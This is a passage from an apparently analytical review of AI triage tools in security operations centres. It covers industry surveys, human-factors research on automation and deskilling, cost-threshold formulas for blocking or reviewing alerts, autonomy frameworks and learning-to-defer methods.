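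Participants also felt they had to keep up with attackers. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 95% of respondents believed attackers were using AI. Attackers' use of AI justifies some defensive uses more than others. For example, it is a good reason to speed up containment but a weaker one for letting a model write reports.

The benefits are also easier to see than the drawbacks. An engineer whose SOC was testing automated report writing told the researchers that the quality might not satisfy customers, but later said the tool was in production. Analysts immediately notice the hours they save on reports, whereas a missed attack may be discovered months later or never. This difference would encourage a SOC to adopt such tools even if everyone in it understood the risks.

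The study by Thurner and colleagues probably overstates security staff's general enthusiasm for language models, because the researchers recruited people who already had experience with them and asked these participants to design an ideal workflow around one. The pressure the participants described is believable, but a sample of 25 such volunteers can't show how common it is across SOCs.

### Backlogs, use and trust in numbers

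Surveys reach more people, but security vendors pay for many of them, and reports of long backlogs help to sell automation. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports on a Ponemon Institute survey commissioned by Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security operations. The average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven staff to manage them and investigated 37%. That is about 1,600 investigations a day, or 229 per person. Even if all seven did nothing else for eight hours, they would have about two minutes per alert, so either software does much of this work or "investigated" often means a quick look.

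The vendor Prophet Security reports very different numbers in its *State of AI in the SOC 2026*. The median organisation received roughly 100 alerts a day, and the mean was close to 1,000 because a few organisations received far more than the rest. A thorough investigation took 75 minutes on average. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap between the two surveys. The experts who helped Alahmadi and colleagues test their survey used "alert" for the output of a single security tool, and "alarm" for what the central system raises after combining several alerts. A SOC that counts alerts will report a much larger workload than one that counts alarms.

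SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by TandemTrace, calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend ten minutes on each alert. The arithmetic is correct, as the work would take 750 hours, or about 94 eight-hour shifts. But the calculation assumes that analysts handle every alert separately, although one decision can often close a group of benign triggers. The paper also reports that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace. The backlog is real, but these figures are not good enough to calculate how much work a particular SOC should delegate.

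The best recent figures on AI use come from SANS Institute, although it sells training and takes sponsorship from vendors. In its survey of 444 SOC staff, 43% used AI or machine learning tools outside any defined workflow, and 36% used them within one.

Bromiley surveyed 536 people whose organisations were using AI or planning to. His survey had 14 sponsors, which SANS Institute (2026) lists and which include Google and Microsoft, and he works for Prophet Security himself. Respondents marked the kinds of decision they would be confident to leave to AI without human involvement:

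| Decision | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Classifying threats | 49% |
| Ranking vulnerabilities by priority | 40% |
| Triage and ranking of alerts | 37% |
| Incident response | 37% |
| Confirming that a threat is real | 30% |
| Detecting unusual behaviour | 29% |

No task reached half. Ranking vulnerabilities came second, although the German CERT staff wanted people to judge criticality. The low figure for confirming threats fits what Thurner and colleagues heard, that models lack local knowledge.

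Bromiley also asked how often an AI security tool had misled the respondent's team in the past year. Nearly two-thirds said at least once, including 9% who said more than 20 times, and 32% said never. Respondents could count only the errors they noticed, so those who said never may have had an excellent tool or may not have checked its output. Only 25% tracked recall, which could help distinguish the two cases, while 45% tracked savings in time and cost. A tool that discards more alerts will appear to save more time and money even if some of those alerts were real attacks.

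### Managers and analysts

Managers tend to describe the work more favourably than their staff do. SANS Institute found that 59% of senior security leaders thought management paid close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, compared with 32% of practitioners. In Bromiley's survey, 50% of leaders and 36% of practitioners said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk. Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners* reports a wider gap in a survey by the vendor Exabeam, where 71% of executives and 22% of analysts thought AI had significantly improved productivity.

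SANS surveyed leaders separately, and they may work for different kinds of organisation, so these surveys don't show that managers and analysts in the same SOC disagree. Only 69 leaders answered the SOC survey and 57 the AI survey, and a 14-point gap in the AI survey could be partly chance. However, in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) found disagreements between SOC managers and their analysts that they thought could make SOCs less effective.

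The gap over AI risk programmes matters most for supervision. A manager who believes a formal programme exists may let a tool act more freely, assuming that somebody reviews its output. If the analysts have never heard of the programme, the output may go unreviewed.

In Thurner and colleagues' study, managers stressed the value of automation, while analysts stressed the need to verify results by hand. The researchers did not design the study to compare roles, and some participants don't fit the pattern. An analyst would let software lock accounts, and a SOC manager described how staff stop reviewing. Managers also worried about blame. One CISO asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake. Analysts who expect to take the blame have good reason to want time for checking, but managers usually decide how much time they get.

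### What people say about their own checking

Interviews help explain why people would delegate a task and what stops them. For instance, system logs might show that an analyst never reverses automatic account locks, but not that she accepts them because an administrator can undo them in the morning. However, she can't tell interviewers how often the locks are wrong, and she may overstate how thoroughly she checks.

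Thurner and colleagues found several gaps between advice and practice. Nearly all participants mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies a model with relevant documents before it answers, but only one reported using it. Participants recommended running models on the organisation's own computers, yet 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud models. One CISO said employees had forwarded work data to private email accounts so they could put it into ChatGPT. Several participants also said that colleagues reviewed every important output, but the study included no independent check of this.

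Even honest and careful analysts may not know how they reach a decision. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six past cases from their own SOC and asked them to give a verdict and a reason for each, without using AI. The analysts got 60 of 72 verdicts right (83%), but gave a valid reason for only 22 of those 60. Some just repeated the name of the alert. Neither confidence nor experience reliably predicted who would explain well. The analysts had only about five minutes per case, so some may have understood more than they wrote down, and results from one SOC may not hold elsewhere.

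Afterwards, the analysts often told the researchers that information had been missing. Nearly all of it was in the logs or the equipment database, but the analysts had not found it in time. A designer who had only interviewed them might have added more data to the screen and made the problem worse.

The same caution applies when analysts say that they check an AI tool's verdicts. A SOC can test that claim by recording how long analysts spend on each verdict before approving it, which evidence they open and how often they overrule the tool. It can also add a few old cases with deliberately wrong verdicts, without telling the analysts, and count how many they catch.

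## Human-factors theory on how delegation weakens supervision

A SOC manager's colleagues gradually stopped reviewing a tool's output. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have described this behavior for decades. Most of their research comes from cockpits and industrial plants, but it helps explain how an analyst can keep the authority to approve actions and still lose control, often because of something the machine did long before she was asked to approve anything.

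### Four stages of one tool

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, so a single rating for the whole system, from manual to fully automatic, hides the differences between stages.

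Take a tool that handles reports like the post about the remote-access gateway:

| Stage | What the tool does | What the analyst can do about a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Follows a list of sources and drops reports that match no product in use | Nothing, unless she looks through the dropped reports |
| Analysis | Merges duplicates, extracts version numbers, scores credibility | Compare the result with the original posts |
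| Decision | Recommends a warning or no action | Reject the recommendation |
| Action | Sends the warning or blocks the address | Send a correction or lift the block, perhaps after some harm |

Suppose a team can use the same algorithm either to recommend a decision on every report or to filter the reports and leave the decisions to the analyst. Out of 100 real threats, the algorithm misclassifies ten. If it only recommends, those ten reach the analyst marked "no action". An analyst who accepts nine in ten wrong recommendations still catches one of them, and a more sceptical colleague might catch five. If it filters, both analysts miss all ten, however careful or experienced they are, because they never see those reports. The filter still looks like the more cautious design because a person makes every final decision.

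This comparison makes filters look a little worse than they are, since few teams have time to read everything. Ranking the reports and keeping the low-ranked ones in view can save much of the same time, though this helps only if analysts look at them. A filter that drops only reports about products the team's clients could not possibly run takes away very little control. By contrast, a tool that blocks addresses within seconds can do more damage at the action stage than most filters do at the first stage.

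The four stages are more useful for finding where a tool removes information than for predicting how staff will react. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about plants where a machine runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Its argument is based on other people's studies.

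A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. In a SOC, a triage tool might close the alerts about mistyped passwords and scheduled backups, and leave analysts with those that fit no known pattern.

Operators who delegate a task to automation lose practice at it. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that a working knowledge of a plant develops only through use and feedback. But operators usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than normal after losing practice. An analyst who has spent a year approving a tool's "harmless" verdicts on remote logins may have to judge an odd login herself when the tool fails.

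The loss of skill caused by delegation may go unnoticed for a while. Bainbridge observed that the people monitoring the automated plants of her day were former manual operators who still relied on their old skills, and that later generations would not have those skills. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) similarly argues that if AI does all the basic triage and log analysis, junior security staff lose the work through which they would have become senior experts, though the paper does not measure this loss.

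A company installs a machine because it decides faster or better than people, then asks a person to check its decisions. If the machine weighs more factors than the person can, and does so more quickly, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. She thought that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a pace that they can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. A SOC that followed this advice would have to slow down a tool it had bought for its speed.

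Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. She suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. A SOC could do either fairly easily by giving analysts some alerts each week without the tool's verdict, or by replaying old cases. Old cases can't prepare analysts for a completely new kind of attack, just as Bainbridge noted that simulators can't prepare operators for unknown faults.

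Her argument fits some security work better than other work. She noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience, and SOC analysts are usually in that position. Analysts who investigate 30 difficult alerts a day stay in practice with difficult alerts, but they lose practice with the kinds the tool closes, and so become worse at recognising when it has closed one wrongly.

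### Awareness, vigilance and over-reliance

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening in a system and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge described plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no such preparation and must act on minimal information. *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, warns that users cannot sustain situation awareness passively.

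For a SOC analyst, awareness includes knowing which servers the administrators are patching this week and which department has just hired a contractor in another country. Analysts probably learn much of this by handling harmless alerts. A tool that closes those alerts saves a lot of tedious work, but it also gives analysts fewer chances to learn what normal activity looks like.

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Citing experiments by Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. That limit does not transfer directly to an alert queue, where a lot happens and nearly all of it is harmless. But in Axelsson's example of a small site, an analyst who closed every alarm unread would be right about 499 times in 500, so experience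 would give her little reason to look closely.

Checking what a good filter discards is even less rewarding. If a filter discards 1,000 alerts a day, and one of them each month is a real attack, an analyst who reads 20 discarded alerts a day finds an attack about once every four years. She gets almost no feedback on whether she is still checking properly.

Test cases could help keep analysts alert, but Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. A SOC can reduce this risk by telling analysts that it mixes in test cases, and revealing afterwards which ones they were. Bainbridge also doubted that keeping a log would make operators pay attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A compulsory "reason for approval" box could easily fail in the same way.

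Over-reliance leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. Liu and Gao (2026) apply this distinction in *Trusting the Tool*, a study of AI models that look for vulnerabilities in code. They gave the models notes from a code-analysis tool, some of which they had made false. False assurances that a safety check existed lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it, because a model told that a check was missing looked for it and found it.

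The result is a warning to any SOC that plans to have one AI model check another. People may behave differently, but a similar effect in analysts would not be surprising, because an alarm gives them something specific to look for and an assurance gives them a reason to stop looking.

### Measurements of skill loss

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas and then used it on some days but not others. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after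 a familiarisation period, the rate fell to 22.4% in examinations done without AI. With AI it was 25.3%, also below the original rate, though that difference could be due to chance.

Chance alone probably does not explain the fall in unaided detection, but the doctors may not have lost skill. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload might have lowered detection. He also questioned whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience had really lost skill in three months or had just changed their habits. Retraining would do little for doctors who still had the skill but had got used to relying on the AI.

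A Norwegian trial found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they used AI and 30.0% after it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline among the Polish doctors may be temporary, because their unaided work got worse while they were still using AI on other days.

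That would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. But the experienced Norwegian doctors had gained no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. Their results are also too imprecise to rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

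Experiments outside medicine also suggest that effort is part of the explanation. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI help with 12 fraction problems and then lost it solved fewer of the following problems, and skipped more, than people who had never had help. They are very unlikely to have forgotten how fractions work in that time. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar gap in logic puzzles once nobody had AI, with 3.42 correct items a minute against 3.86. However, participants in that study had chosen whether to ask for help, so the weaker ones may have asked more often.

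A month-long study by Rani and colleagues, described in *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), had people judge claims, which is the closest task to rating the credibility of a threat report. Talking to an AI helped them while it was available, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group, so tiredness or harder claims could have contributed to the decline.

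The design of the tool also seems to matter. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which school students practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot. When it was taken away, they did worse than students who had practised without AI. An AI tutor designed to guide students largely avoided the problem. A triage tool could similarly point analysts to the relevant records before it shows a verdict, though triage would be somewhat slower.

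No study appears to have measured the same effect in security analysts, and the size of the colonoscopy effect should not be applied to them. Doctors using AI still perform the whole examination and see the full image, whereas a triage tool can keep a case from reaching an analyst at all, so analysts might lose more practice. But security knowledge goes out of date quickly as products and attacks change, so some of what analysts forget would have become useless anyway.

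Measuring the effect in a SOC would be harder than in a clinic. Doctors find an adenoma in roughly a quarter of examinations, but real attacks are so rare that researchers would have to use prepared cases. They could start with an exercise like that of Moosmann and colleagues, in which analysts judged past cases without AI, and run it before and after a SOC introduces a tool. However, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison cannot separate lost skill from lower effort or a change in the cases. It proposes introducing the tool to teams in random order, so that researchers can compare teams that have it with teams still waiting.

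### Why a verdict is harder to supervise than a vehicle

An analyst can't tell from a "harmless" verdict on an alert whether it is correct. To find out, she has to open the login records, identify the computer's owner and check whether a backup was due, which is most of the work her employer bought the tool to do. A delivery drone is easier to supervise because the supervisor can see its position on a map, knows where it should be going, and can correct a wrong turn without flying the whole route herself.

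If an analyst repeats every 20-minute investigation to check a tool's verdicts, the tool saves her no time. If she repeats only one in ten, it saves 90% of the time, but she takes the other nine verdicts on trust. This is true even if a formal rule makes her responsible for every verdict.

The analyst also learns about mistakes much later than the drone's supervisor, if at all. The drone soon reaches its destination or fails to, but an intrusion may go unnoticed for months. Because attackers hide their traces, even a complete second investigation may not settle whether the first was right.

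Some outputs are much easier to check than others. Analysts can compare an extracted version number with its source sentence in a few seconds. They can confirm an "attack" verdict from a log entry that shows the attack, but no single entry can show that an alert is harmless, because evidence of an attack may be in a record nobody checked. Research summarised by Liu and Gao found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer takes little effort compared with doing the task alone. Explanations will therefore probably help least with "harmless" verdicts, where a mistake lets an attack through. A tool could make these verdicts somewhat easier to check by listing the records it searched and those it could not reach, so that an analyst might notice, for example, that the mail server's logs were not searched.

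### How much control analysts had before

These arguments assume that analysts had control to lose, but many had very little. With eleven seconds per alert, staff at the US supercomputing centre could not have supervised much by hand. Thurner and colleagues note that manually checking many false positives itself increases the risk of overlooking real threats. The fair comparison is with what analysts managed before the tool arrived, when many SOCs left part of the queue unread.

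Suppose 1,000 alerts arrive and an analyst has time to read 400. If she picks them at random and recognises 90% of the attacks she reads about, she finds 36% of all attacks. If a filter instead selects 400 alerts containing 80% of the attacks, and she still recognises 90% of those she reads about, she finds 72% with the same amount of reading. In both cases she never sees the other 600 alerts. At the same recognition rate, she would do worse with the filter than by choosing at random only if it kept fewer than 40% of the attacks.

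Some older experiments support the idea that help is most useful to busy people. In one that Bainbridge cites, people controlled a single process better by hand but performed better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, operators with a light workload let the computer make most of the assignments, while those with a heavy workload overrode it much more often. That result is the opposite of what Thurner and colleagues' participants feared from hurried analysts, although operators in a control task may find it easier to see when the computer is wrong. Bainbridge also cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer too.

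An analyst who finds twice as many attacks does not necessarily have more control over her work. She gains control if she can adjust the filter, inspect what it drops and spend the time she saves on difficult cases. If her manager responds to the tool by cutting two posts, she may soon have as little time per alert as before. The other 600 alerts used to sit in the queue as a visible backlog, which she could use to ask for more staff. If the tool closes them as "harmless", the backlog disappears, and it looks as though somebody has checked them.

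## Formal rules for dividing decisions between analyst and algorithm

A tool that closes 600 alerts without an analyst reading them follows some rule for choosing them, even if nobody has written it down. Writing the rule as a formula forces the designer to assign a number to the harm from each kind of mistake. It also lets the designer calculate how careless a reviewer would have to be before the SOC did better without the review. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a criterion of this kind for choosing between a person and a machine. It compares how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, and accounts for the harm those errors do and the prior probability of a failure.

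### The cost rule

Suppose an algorithm estimates a probability *p* that an internet address belongs to an attacker. Let *M* be the cost of a missed attack and *B* the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless address. Ignoring the address is a mistake only if the threat is real, so its expected cost is *pM*. Blocking is a mistake only if the address is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*B* < *pM*, which rearranges to

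*p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *M*).

If *B* = 2,000 and *M* = 50,000, the threshold is 2,000 ÷ 52,000, or 3.8%. The tool should therefore block an address even if it is 96% likely to be harmless, because a missed attack costs 25 times as much as a wrong block. All figures in this example are illustrative.

Now add an analyst who can review the case first. The review costs *c* in working time. The analyst misses a share *m* of real threats and wrongly blocks a share *f* of harmless cases, so

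cost of review = *c* + *pmM* + (1 − *p*)*fB*.

Suppose a review costs 50 and the analyst wrongly blocks 5% of harmless cases. The table compares the options for a careful analyst, who misses 10% of threats, and for one who often accepts the algorithm's wrong "harmless" verdicts and misses 50%.

| Threat probability | Ignore | Block | Review, 10% missed | Review, 50% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
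| 0.1% | 50 | 1,998 | 155 | 175 |
| 1% | 500 | 1,980 | 199 | 399 |
| 4% | 2,000 | 1,920 | 346 | 1,146 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 1,800 | 640 | 2,640 |
| 30% | 15,000 | 1,400 | 1,620 | 7,620 |

With the careful analyst, the cost of review simplifies to 150 + 4,900*p*. This equals the cost of ignoring at *p* = 150 ÷ 45,100 and the cost of blocking at *p* = 1,850 ÷ 6,900, so review is cheapest when *p* is between about 0.3% and 27%. With the deferential analyst, the range is about 0.6% to 7%. If she missed 90% of threats, review would be cheapest only between 2.9% and 3.9%. Experiments have to measure how far real analysts defer to wrong verdicts.

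A SOC incurs avoidable costs if it assumes that analysts review cases carefully when they actually defer to the algorithm. At a threat probability of 10%, for example, it gives an analyst the final say at an expected cost of 2,640, although blocking the address automatically would have an expected cost of only 1,800.

Under this rule, review saves most where ignoring and blocking cost about the same, because the automatic choice is least certain there. At 4%, review saves 1,574 compared with the better automatic option, but at 20% it saves only 470. A SOC that can block automatically should therefore not simply send analysts the alerts with the highest scores.

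At the other end, most alerts fall well below the range. About 0.01% of the alerts at the US supercomputing centre were connected to a successful attack. At that probability, ignoring an alert costs 5 on average and reviewing it costs 150, so a review is worthwhile only if an algorithm finds evidence that raises the estimate more than thirtyfold. If anything, this comparison overstates the case for review, because one attack often sets off several alerts and an analyst who misses one may still catch the attack.

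### Putting numbers on mistakes

Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades to decide whether to treat, test or wait. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed how researchers estimate the probability of tuberculosis at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Calculations of expected harm and benefit put this threshold at about 2–3%, but most doctors, when asked directly, said they would not treat below 20–50%.

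Regret may explain part of the gap. Doctors seem to mind a death caused by unnecessary treatment more than one caused by withholding treatment. In a Rwandan study that de Rooij and colleagues describe, the calculated threshold rose from 2.8% to 11.9% when the researchers included cost and regret. An analyst may reason similarly if everyone will know she took the payroll system offline but nobody will trace a missed attack to her. If a wrong block feels to her like a cost of 20,000 instead of 2,000, her threshold rises from 3.8% to 29%. She is including regret, which the formula left out, though her manager may see this as poor judgement.

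A single threshold for a whole SOC makes little sense either. Among South African patients with HIV, the treatment threshold for possible tuberculosis was 3.4% for an unstable hospital patient and about 80% for a stable one. Similarly, *B* is much larger for a hospital's medication server than for a spare laptop, and it depends on how quickly somebody can reverse the block.

Review time is easier to price. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) models the economics of language models in SOCs, including the time analysts spend checking output and redoing work the model got wrong. Most configurations lost money. For the most accurate models, under low uncertainty, full autonomy raised the capital spending that a SOC could justify from about 10% of its baseline operating costs to 80–90%. Removing the penalty for rework raised it only to 20%. But Casoria and colleagues assume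 that the final output is always as good as a human's, so a mistake causes extra work but never a breach. This assumption leaves out *M* and makes autonomy look much more attractive.

Some designers include the difference in costs but give no figure for it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a triage system in which one language model makes the final judgment. The model's instructions state that the cost of a missed attack "substantially exceeds" that of passing a harmless event to an analyst. If "substantially" means twice as much, the model should pass on any event with more than a 33% chance of being an attack, but if it means a hundred times as much, the threshold is 1%. The designers leave the choice of threshold to the model, so an analyst who disagrees with it has no number to change.

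A tool's confidence threshold can also guard against the less important mistake. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a simulation that used a language model's verdicts on 73 attack cases from a two-day run. Under one policy, a simulated analyst reviewed every alert. Under another, the tool immediately isolated the computer or account if the model classified the alert as malicious with at least 80% confidence, closed the alert if the model classified it as benign, and sent all other alerts to the analyst.

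Automatic response cut the median time to contain an attack from 28.7 minutes to 8.9, and reviews from 76 a day to 6. But it contained only 17 attacks, compared with 32 when the analyst reviewed everything. Raising the confidence threshold to 95% reduced wrongful containments, the less serious mistake, from 2 a day to 1.3. The tool needed no minimum confidence to close an alert. Under the illustrative costs above, closing alerts needs the strictest threshold, because the tool should close one without review only if the chance of a threat is below 0.3%.

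### Confidence scores tied to costs

An analyst who sees an alert scored "30% malicious" might reasonably close it because it is probably harmless. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing her what the score implies given the costs of errors. They set the cost of a missed attack at 10 and of a false alarm at 1. The cost rule then gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1%, so the tool would recommend passing a 30% alert on for investigation.

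They compared three interfaces, using two standard classifiers and UNSW-NB15, a public set of network records. The baseline passed on alerts scoring at least 50%. A "misaligned" interface showed raw confidence scores, and the researchers assumed analysts would then pass on only alerts scoring at least 70%. The "aligned" interface used the 9.1% threshold and calibrated scores, adjusted to better match the actual frequency of attacks.

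| Classifier and interface | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest, aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

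Chowdhury and Tanvir did not test these interfaces on people. They modeled each analyst as a threshold, and the aligned analyst followed every recommendation. They designed a study with 40 students and practitioners but left it for future work. Their results therefore show that a lower threshold misses fewer attacks, which is almost bound to be true, but not whether a better display would persuade an analyst to use a lower threshold. With the random forest, the "misaligned" interface even had a slightly lower cost than the baseline.

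The aligned interface also has a safety rule that passes on any alert with a calibrated score between 45% and 55%, because scores in that range are uncertain. This rule can't change a decision, since every such alert is already far above the 9.1% threshold. An uncertainty rule can keep analysts from closing real attacks only if it marks alerts close to the threshold the tool actually uses.

False alarms rose by about half in both aligned conditions. The cost model assigns a cost of 1 to each false alarm, whether it is the first of the day or the five-hundredth, so it can't represent an analyst who gets tired and starts closing alerts unread. The proposal is still sensible because a screen that displays the assumed costs gives the analyst something specific to dispute, provided the scores are accurate enough to use in this way.

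### Autonomy as a function of trust

Other researchers set the level of system autonomy for a whole task. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, define five levels, adapted from a standard for self-driving cars. At Level 0 people do everything. The tool gives advice at Level 1, waits for approval of critical actions at Level 2, acts under supervision at Level 3 and runs with minimal oversight at Level 4. A formula is meant to link these levels to the task:

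*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*).

Here *A* is system autonomy, *C* is task complexity, *R* is task risk and *T* is trust in the tool, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk count. More complexity or risk lowers autonomy, and more trust raises it.

Trust dominates the result. If *T* is 1, the last bracket is zero and the tool gets full autonomy however risky the task is. If both weights are 0.5 and complexity and risk are at their maximum, the formula reduces to *A* = *T*, so a tool with a trust score of 0.95 would handle the most dangerous task in the SOC at Level 4. A designer using the cost rule would want to know what happens in the remaining 5% of cases.

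The framework also has smaller problems. It assigns Level 3 to values of about 0.7–0.8 and Level 4 to 0.9–1.0, so a result of 0.85 belongs to neither. With both weights at 1, a complex, risky task and an untrusted tool give an autonomy of −1. A designer could easily fix these faults, but they suggest that nobody has used the formula to set a real tool's level.

Mohsin and colleagues calculate trust as a weighted average of how well the tool explains itself, its past performance and its certainty. A SOC could measure some of these inputs:

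- **Complexity:** the median time analysts need for a task, or the number of data sources they have to consult.
- **Risk:** estimates of *B* and *M* for the systems concerned.
- **Past performance:** the share of correct verdicts in a random sample that includes alerts the tool closed.
- **Certainty:** the tool's probability scores, if they match how often it is right.
- **Explanation:** how many planted errors analysts catch with the explanation and without it.

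Asking analysts how much they trust the tool would be much easier, and it would fit the framework's definition of trust as an analyst's confidence in the AI. Trust measured this way would reinforce itself, because more trust gives a filter more autonomy, and a more autonomous filter shows analysts fewer of the mistakes that would lower their trust.

The framework also sets human involvement at *H* = 1 − *A*, where *A* is system autonomy, so any increase in system autonomy reduces human involvement. This definition can't represent cases where the system and its operators both have high autonomy, such as when a tool blocks addresses by itself under rules its analysts wrote.

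The case study tested an assistant called CyberAlly, built on OpenAI's GPT models, in simulated attacks on a port, with four attackers and ten defenders in each exercise. Mohsin and colleagues report that the share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time from three hours to one, and average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. They don't describe a comparison group that faced the same attacks without the assistant, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The developers had also trained CyberAlly partly on data from five such exercises, which may have made the attacks easier for it to recognise.

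At first the analysts checked everything CyberAlly produced. By the final scenario it handled most routine work on its own, which the researchers describe as earned trust. They may be right, but the SOC manager whose staff began to skip reviews described much the same sequence. The results don't include a count of the attacks CyberAlly missed, which would help show whether the trust was earned. They also don't give values for complexity, risk or trust, so the exercises tested the assistant but not the formula.

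### Learning when to ask

Instead of fixing thresholds by hand, a designer can train an algorithm to decide which cases to pass to a person. The simplest method passes on every case where the classifier's uncertainty exceeds a limit. As *FiFAR* (2023) explains, this takes no account of how well the person would do. In learning to defer, the system also learns where people are likely to be right. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) gives the quantity that training should minimise, which in simplified form is

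loss = (1 − *d*) × machine's cost + *d* × analyst's cost,

where *d* is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it decides by itself. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 20% of odd logins and 20% of encrypted transfers, while an analyst is wrong about 5% of the logins and 30% of the transfers. An uncertainty limit treats the two groups alike. A system that has learned to defer passes on the logins and keeps the transfers.

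An algorithm that learns how to divide decisions with an analyst needs examples of the analyst's decisions together with the right answers. *FiFAR* notes that most methods require a prediction from every team member on every training case, which is often unrealistic, and that they often ignore how much work each person can take on. A SOC may also never find out whether an alert that everyone considered harmless really was.

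Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* that they knew of no earlier use of the method for ranking alerts. In their system, a group of classifiers gives each alert one of five priorities, from "normal" to "critical". A second algorithm either accepts that priority or defers to an analyst, and learns from the analyst's answer. It earns 9 points for deferring a critical alert that the classifiers got wrong, and fewer for deferring a less serious alert they got wrong. It loses 5 points for deferring an alert they got right.

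Under the cost rule, and leaving aside effects on later rewards, these points imply that deferring a critical alert is worthwhile only if the chance of a classifier error exceeds 5 ÷ (5 + 9), or 36%. With a missed attack at 50,000 and a review at 50, the threshold would be far lower. Jalalvand and colleagues presented the values as adjustable and did not try to optimise them, but a SOC that copied them would be making a decision about risk without noticing.

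If the system accepts a priority, it scores zero whether the priority was right or wrong. It therefore gets no feedback about mistakes in the alerts it doesn't defer, just as analysts get none about what a filter hides. During training it sometimes defers at random, which reveals a few of these mistakes, but it does this less often over time.

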